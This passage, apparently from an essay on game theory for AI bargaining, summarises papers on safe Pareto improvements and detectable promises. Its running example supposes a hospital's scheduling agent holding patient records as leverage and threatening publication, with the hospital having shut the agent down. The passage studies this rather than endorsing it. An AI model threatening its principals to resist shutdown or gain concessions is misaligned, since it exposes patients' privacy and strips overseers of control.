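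Payments can make such arrangements possible in more situations. *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) analyses a game in which each side loses 9 in a clash. Letting one side compensate the other halves the gap between every outcome and the best one available to each player, so each side loses only 2 in a clash. The paper also shows that contracts with an outside party could make improvements possible in almost any game where one side's gain is not always the other's loss. These results assume that both sides can make binding commitments, which a hospital and its scheduling agent currently have no reliable way to make.

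*Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) studies promises whose breach the other side can detect afterwards, such as a promise not to take a certain action. This condition fits a promise not to publish records better than a promise to delete them, because publication is visible. But the hospital would detect the breach only after the records had been published, and it would need some way to penalise an agent it had already shut down.

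DiGiovanni worries that people or AI systems may make crude commitments now that rule out such agreements later. A hospital could make that mistake by vowing never to negotiate with any AI on any subject. It can instead refuse every concession under threat but stay free to honour offers it made before any threat.
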